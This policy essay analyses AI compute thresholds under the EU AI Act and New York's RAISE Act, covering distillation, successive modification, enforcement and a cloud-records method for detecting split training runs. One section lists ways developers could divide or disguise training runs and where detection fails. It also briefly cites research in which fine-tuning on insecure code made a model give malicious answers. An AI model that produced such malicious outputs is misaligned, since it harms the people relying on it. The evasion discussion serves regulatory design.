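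The total is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the limit. If the developer had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the total would be 5.3 × 10^24. Including the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher would bring the total to more than ten times the limit. The student's developer probably doesn't know the teacher's size and would have to guess how much compute generating the answers took. The guess hardly matters in this case, because the teacher would have to be about 40 times larger for the total to exceed the limit. The Commission could still designate the student if it proved capable enough.

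In a single modification, the company adds 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times what DeepSeek used to train V3. The original model was so large that this is just under 32% of its compute, which is below the Commission's one-third indicator. The company could still be a provider if the model changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

If the company could not estimate the original compute, the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and the same modification would make it a provider. If both estimates are available but accurate only to within 30%, the true share could be anywhere between 17% and 59%.

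Several companies could modify a model in succession. Company A takes the original model, which is below the limit, and trains it further. B then trains A's version further, and C trains B's. Together they add 95% of the original compute. A single company that did all this work at once would clearly become a provider, and the law would presume that its model posed systemic risk. But each of the three companies adds less than a third of the original compute, and the guidelines contain no rule for adding their modifications together.

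The final model still has a cumulative total above 10^25, because C must count the compute behind the parameters it inherited. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission. C isn't a provider under the one-third test, and the original developer did none of the later work and may not know about it. The Commission could argue that raising a model's total above the limit is a significant change in systemic risk, which would make C the provider.

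It also isn't clear what B and C should measure their modifications against. If "the original model" means the version each of them received, the allowance grows at every step, and eight companies modifying the model in turn could multiply its compute almost tenfold ((4/3)^8 ≈ 10). The guidelines also don't specify whether one company that modifies a model three times must add up the compute it used. If A, B and C were all working for the same client, the client would probably be the provider, since the Act also covers someone who has a model developed.

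The rule fails when training is split, even though the amounts of compute are easy to add. American banks must combine cash deposits when they know the money belongs to one person, but a similar rule might not cover A, B and C, who may be strangers with no common purpose. The Commission could instead count all the training since the last version for which a provider took responsibility, but C would then need records from A and B. A hospital that made a tiny adjustment to C's model might also become responsible for the work of all three, so the rule would have to ignore small additions.

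### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to be unchanged. Their publication page is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake.

The 10^25 limit also seems unchanged by the summer 2026 amendments. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists their main effects as later dates for high-risk systems, new bans and stronger enforcement tools. Artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years, although the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Raising the limit would subject fewer companies to those duties but would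 also leave more capable models below it.

By early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have designated any model below the limit, though it has had the power to do so since August 2025. Either it has found no suitable case or it has preferred other methods.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes, order a model off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission first used these powers later that month, to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August.

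One set of requests concerned the safety, security and monitoring of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. These accounts mention no dispute about a compute total, though the full requests aren't public.

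The Commission has limited staff to investigate such a dispute. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The Commission also has the scientific panel, whose 60 experts had held their first meeting by the start of August, and a new tool for whistleblowers, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times). An employee who knows the real size of a training run may be the Commission's best source, because outsiders can rarely see it.

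An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, goes further and calls for the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, including their declarations about compute. Its signatories, who include several campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

### Checking the total with cloud records

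The Commission can check a company's arithmetic, but it usually relies on the company for the number of parameters and training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model after its release, but not the tokens used to train it. If the company rented its chips, the cloud provider has separate records of how many it used and for how long. Seferis and Fist's method, published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, is based on those records.

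A developer could divide or disguise a training run in at least three ways. It could train a model in stages and move the unfinished model from one account to another. It could train in several places at the same time and regularly combine the results. Or it could make the run look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a service answering customers.

The method relies on cloud companies to identify their customers and share information about large jobs, using records of increasing detail:

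- the number and type of chips a customer reserves, and for how long;
- the data that moves between the machines and in and out of the data centre, and the energy they use;
- how heavily each chip and its memory are working.

Cloud companies already collect most of these records, though only some collect the chip-level data. For privacy reasons, they don't look at customers' code or training data, and the method doesn't require them to. They could also report customers by code number instead of name.

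Software would compare each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It would class a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and one that exceeds only some of them as possible training. It would then add related jobs together and flag the customer for inspection if the combined figures are too high. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job would do little to avoid detection, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation, speed and data exchange that training needs.

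Seferis and Fist aim to delay evasion rather than prevent it. They assume a developer wants to finish a leading model within about 18 months, so they would regard a delay to three years or more as "effectively safe". Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A customer using fewer chips than that could go unnoticed.

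This approach suits the EU's lower limit less well. Spreading 10^25 FLOP over three years takes only about 260 such chips, and many more customers use that number for ordinary work, so inspectors would face more false alarms. Delay also protects less against a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, since an outdated model may still be able to give that help.

As Seferis and Fist describe it, the method examines one customer at a time, so it can connect two accounts only if the cloud companies know that both belong to the same customer. It would not connect independent companies that modify a model in turn, like A, B and C, because they are different customers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and moving it once between companies would create little traffic. If the model is open-weight, the next company downloads it. The method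 also depends on rented chips, so a developer with its own data centre would be reporting on itself.

The main concern in the paper is simultaneous training that needs very little communication. In the experiments it cites, from 2023 and 2024, researchers trained models with up to a billion parameters on four separate groups of eight chips and cut the communication between groups about 500-fold. That reduction isn't enough to hide a very large run. If each site normally sent two terabytes of updates at each of 100,000 training steps, then after a 500-fold cut it would still send 400 terabytes in total, at regular intervals.

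Training with almost no communication could still escape detection, especially if each site were small. In 2026, researchers simulated training spread over many small sites, but a simulation can't establish that anyone could train a leading model this way. Seferis and Fist think that if this kind of training became practical, regulators might need chips that can securely prove what they have computed. They cite an estimate that building this capability into hardware would take two to four years.

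It is unknown whether any developer has divided a training run to avoid a legal limit. Seferis and Fist cite no real case, but no system exists to look for one, so a case could easily have gone unnoticed. The motive is probably weak in Europe for now, because passing 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties rather than a ban. A developer can also avoid those duties by using less compute, through distillation or better training methods. Both are legal under the Act and cheaper than running a secret project across several cloud providers.

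## New York's distillation clause and the turn to company size

The European Commission leaves a teacher model's training out of its student's compute total. In 2025 the New York legislature tried to cover distilled models by naming distillation in its definition of regulated models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law has no distillation clause. Its coverage depends on a high compute limit and, for the heavier duties, on the revenue of the company that trained the model.

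### What the December text covered

The text that Hochul signed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), classed a model as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. It also included any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, discussed an earlier draft with the same basic design in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek. He wanted the law to cover companies, especially foreign ones, that followed the leaders by distilling their models and so introduced similar risks. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what the law would lose without the clause, given that distillation is cheap and the bill's financial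 limits were high. Bores replied that the law would no longer cover anything like DeepSeek.

The December text would have covered very little of that anyway. Its duties included writing a safety protocol, keeping test records, reporting incidents and not releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. All of them applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that distilled a single model for $6 million would have owned a frontier model but had none of these duties. Bores confirmed on the podcast that developers below the $100 million total could distil without restriction. By his account, twenty distillations at $5 million each would bring a company under the law. At $5.6 million each, the training cost DeepSeek published for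 V3, a company would have needed eighteen models.

The $100 million total affected only distillers. A model in the 10^26 category had to cost more than $100 million by definition, so anyone who had trained one was already a large developer.

The clause would have had more effect on the large developers. A company that trained a model for $300 million and distilled it into a small one for $8 million would have owed the same duties for both. Large laboratories release small models that perform nearly as well as their biggest ones, so this coverage was worth having, though it was not what Bores had described.

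### How the definitions narrowed the clause

The December text defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) used a broader definition with no condition about size or similarity. A developer could have disputed whether each condition in New York's version was met.

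A student model had to be smaller than its teacher, for example, but outsiders rarely know how large a commercial model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a Microsoft paper that put an early version of OpenAI's o1 at about 300 billion parameters, though they warn that this figure could be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has more than twice as many. If the Microsoft figure is right, a lawyer for DeepSeek could have argued that V3 was too big to be o1's student. Because the text did not say how to measure size, the state could have answered that V3 uses only a small share of its parameters at a time.

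The term "supervised learning" would also have left a gap, because it covers training a student to reproduce a teacher's answers but probably not reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. The clause also required the teacher itself to be in the 10^26 category, so it did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. Bores said that o1 had not reached 10^26, and that the clause would therefore not have applied to V3 even if DeepSeek had trained it on o1's answers.

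The $5 million limit applied to the cost of the compute used in the "final training run", at average American cloud rates, but the text did not define where a final run begins. The hypothetical student model from the European examples trains first on ordinary text and then on a teacher model's answers. At the price implied by DeepSeek's published cost, the two stages together cost about $6.3 million, so the clause applies if both count as the final run. If only the second stage counts, the cost is about $170,000 and the clause does not apply.

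Cost is also only a rough guide to how much training changes a model. In research that Labenz contributed to, a team trained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The training cost about $25, one 200,000th of the clause's limit.

Opponents nevertheless described the clause as much broader than it was. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source developers, said the law would bind anyone who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or one distilled from it. The signed text does not support that. An earlier State Senate print of the bill did include a $5 million figure in its definition of a large developer, but in addition to the $100 million total.

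The AI Alliance had a better argument about developers large enough to be covered. It said that a company releasing an open-weight model could not assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from it. If it meant models distilled by others, the bill did not quite require this, because the duties concerned a developer's own frontier models. But the required safety protocol did have to describe tests of whether a model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also had to cover combining the model with other software and using extra computation. These tests might have been more useful than the distillation clause, because they required a company the state could easily identify to consider what others would do with its model.

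### Why the clause disappeared

Hochul opened the negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). SB 53 has no distillation clause. Legislators won back some of what they had passed, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the test based on compute costs or the ban on releasing unsafe models.

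Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the phrase from her approval message. The longer passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) discusses safety frameworks, incident reports and models that third parties have modified, but not distillation. According to Fox News, Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies for the rewrite as a whole. The distillation clause most likely disappeared because the negotiators started from a Californian text that didn't contain one.

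One advantage of matching California was consistency. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that states might answer technical questions about compute differently, so that one state's law covered a model and another's did not. The distillation clause would have created this mismatch, because a model distilled for $6 million would have been a frontier model in New York but unregulated in California.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The December text was due to take effect ninety days after becoming law, on about 19 March. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, so the distillation clause was in force for about a week at most.

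### The rule New York and California now share

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found that SB 53 uses the same definitions, except that New York exempts academic research and requires some connection with the state.

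All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state. The civil penalties in both New York and California apply only to large frontier developers. New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Smaller developers therefore have duties under both laws, but neither law sets a fine for ignoring them.

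Few models come near this limit, and the hypothetical distilled student would reach less than 4% of it. New York's text has no provision for adding the computation used to train the teacher or produce its answers to the student's total, whereas the European Commission at least counts the computation used to generate private training data.

Counting later modifications prevents one company from training a model to just below the limit, releasing it, and continuing the training under a new name. The result is less clear when several companies contribute. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the limit. On a natural reading, a hospital that slightly adjusts an enormous model is therefore not a frontier developer, which avoids one of the difficulties in the European rules. But if four unconnected companies in turn each put 3 × 10^25 operations into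 the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and perhaps none of them is a frontier developer. The law firm Cooley treats the point as unsettled and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

Both states can reconsider the numbers, but changing the threshold would take a vote of the legislature. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, and from 2028 New York's new AI office can suggest changes to the law in its annual report. LawAI had told California's advisers that a compute threshold would go wrong by default, and gave distillation as one reason it might miss models that deserve attention.

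### How affiliates count

A revenue limit gives companies a reason to split up their businesses. Suppose a technology group earns $2 billion a year from advertising, and its AI laboratory earns $50 million. If the limit applied only to the revenue of the company that trained the model, the group could make the laboratory a separate subsidiary, whose revenue would be below $500 million.

New York's law adds the revenue of every affiliate, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Control can be indirect, so the subsidiary's total is still $2.05 billion if a holding company is placed between it and its parent. Banks must look beyond common ownership before adding two businesses' cash deposits together, but common control is enough to combine revenue under the AI laws, even if the companies share no bank account.

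The rule also covers some foreign laboratories that would otherwise look small. If Alibaba's Qwen laboratory trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, Alibaba's income from online shopping would count towards the laboratory's revenue.

Disputes will probably arise over the word "control", which New York's text does not define. A minority investor may supply most of a laboratory's money and chips without controlling it in the usual legal sense, and the investor's revenue would then not count. The law's definition of "person" helps a little. It includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that plan a training run together may count as one developer even if they have different owners. This wording was already in the December text.

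Large frontier developers must also tell the state who owns them. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. That would help officials trace affiliates, but only companies that accept they are large have to file, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A year of those penalties would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the revenue limit. However, the duties are mostly to publish and report, so few companies would reorganise themselves to avoid them.

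The affiliate rule applies only to revenue. The compute limit still applies to each model individually, so a company with no model above the limit is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could train twelve separate models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, more than ten times the limit in total, and neither state's law would cover it.

### Regulating the developer instead

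Ball and Ramakrishnan would close this gap with a trigger that doesn't depend on any particular model. Their illustrative version, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Spending on all twelve models would count toward the same total, so dividing it among them would make no difference.

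They compare AI with banking and medicines. Regulators can approve each drug because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With banks, regulators also supervise the company, because its failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They argue that AI developers resemble banks, since much of the danger depends on how a company guards its models, whom it employs and how it uses its systems internally. For example, a thief who stole a secret training method could do great harm without access to any of the company's models.

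Another argument is that compute is becoming harder to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. They might also have to decide whether a large model's compute counts toward a small model it helped design. Whatever they decide, companies would have a reason to stay just below the limit, and officials would have to audit training runs to check whether they had. A law triggered by a company's spending could avoid most of these questions. It could also require regular reports on all of a company's models, so a developer could not escape a duty by calling a new model a minor update.

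Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through tests of common control in banking. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an attempt to split one would be obvious. This argument is persuasive for companies of this size, although a legislature would do better to copy New York's affiliate definition than to leave the matter to the courts.

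They also describe a compromise in which one very large model brings a company under the law, and the duties then cover the company's wider conduct. California and New York have adopted something close to this. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this design a possible intermediate step, but note that it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute limit.

### Who remains outside

The table applies the three approaches to simple cases. It assumes the models are available in New York and uses the illustrative $1 billion limit for the Carnegie proposal.

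| Case | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | Carnegie proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small company distils one frontier model for $6 million | No duties | No duties | Not covered |
| A leading laboratory distils its own frontier model for $8 million | Full duties for the student too | Duties for the teacher, probably none for the student | Company covered |
| A rich company trains twelve models just below 10^26 | No duties | No duties | Covered |
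| A start-up with no revenue spends $200 million on one model above 10^26 | Full duties | Lighter duties, no listed fines | Not covered |
| A customer combines several companies' models | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

Small distillers escape all three. The student model in the first row could be nearly as capable as its teacher, but a company-size test excludes capability by design. The AI Alliance criticised the original bill for this, saying it disregarded what models can do and penalised well-resourced American companies while leaving smaller foreign ones free to release their models. The objection applies more strongly to the Carnegie proposal, because its limit is higher.

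Each measure of company size lets different developers escape regulation. City & State New York points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenue. A test based on compute costs would have covered more of these companies than a revenue test. A spending test would be hard to apply to private Chinese companies, because American officials would struggle to check what they spend on research. A developer that learns to train good models cheaply would also fall below both a spending limit and a compute limit.

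Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, they write, a rule for the largest companies might be inadequate, though they would still want one. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. A separate rule could work while only a few companies had such models. Once more companies had them, governments might consider restricting who can possess or use them, but this would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other essential services against attack, which would help wherever a dangerous model came from.

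People who combine services are outside these laws because they have not developed a large model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The developers whose models they combine have some responsibility. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A large developer should therefore consider such combinations in its safety framework, but it would see only the requests that reached its own model.
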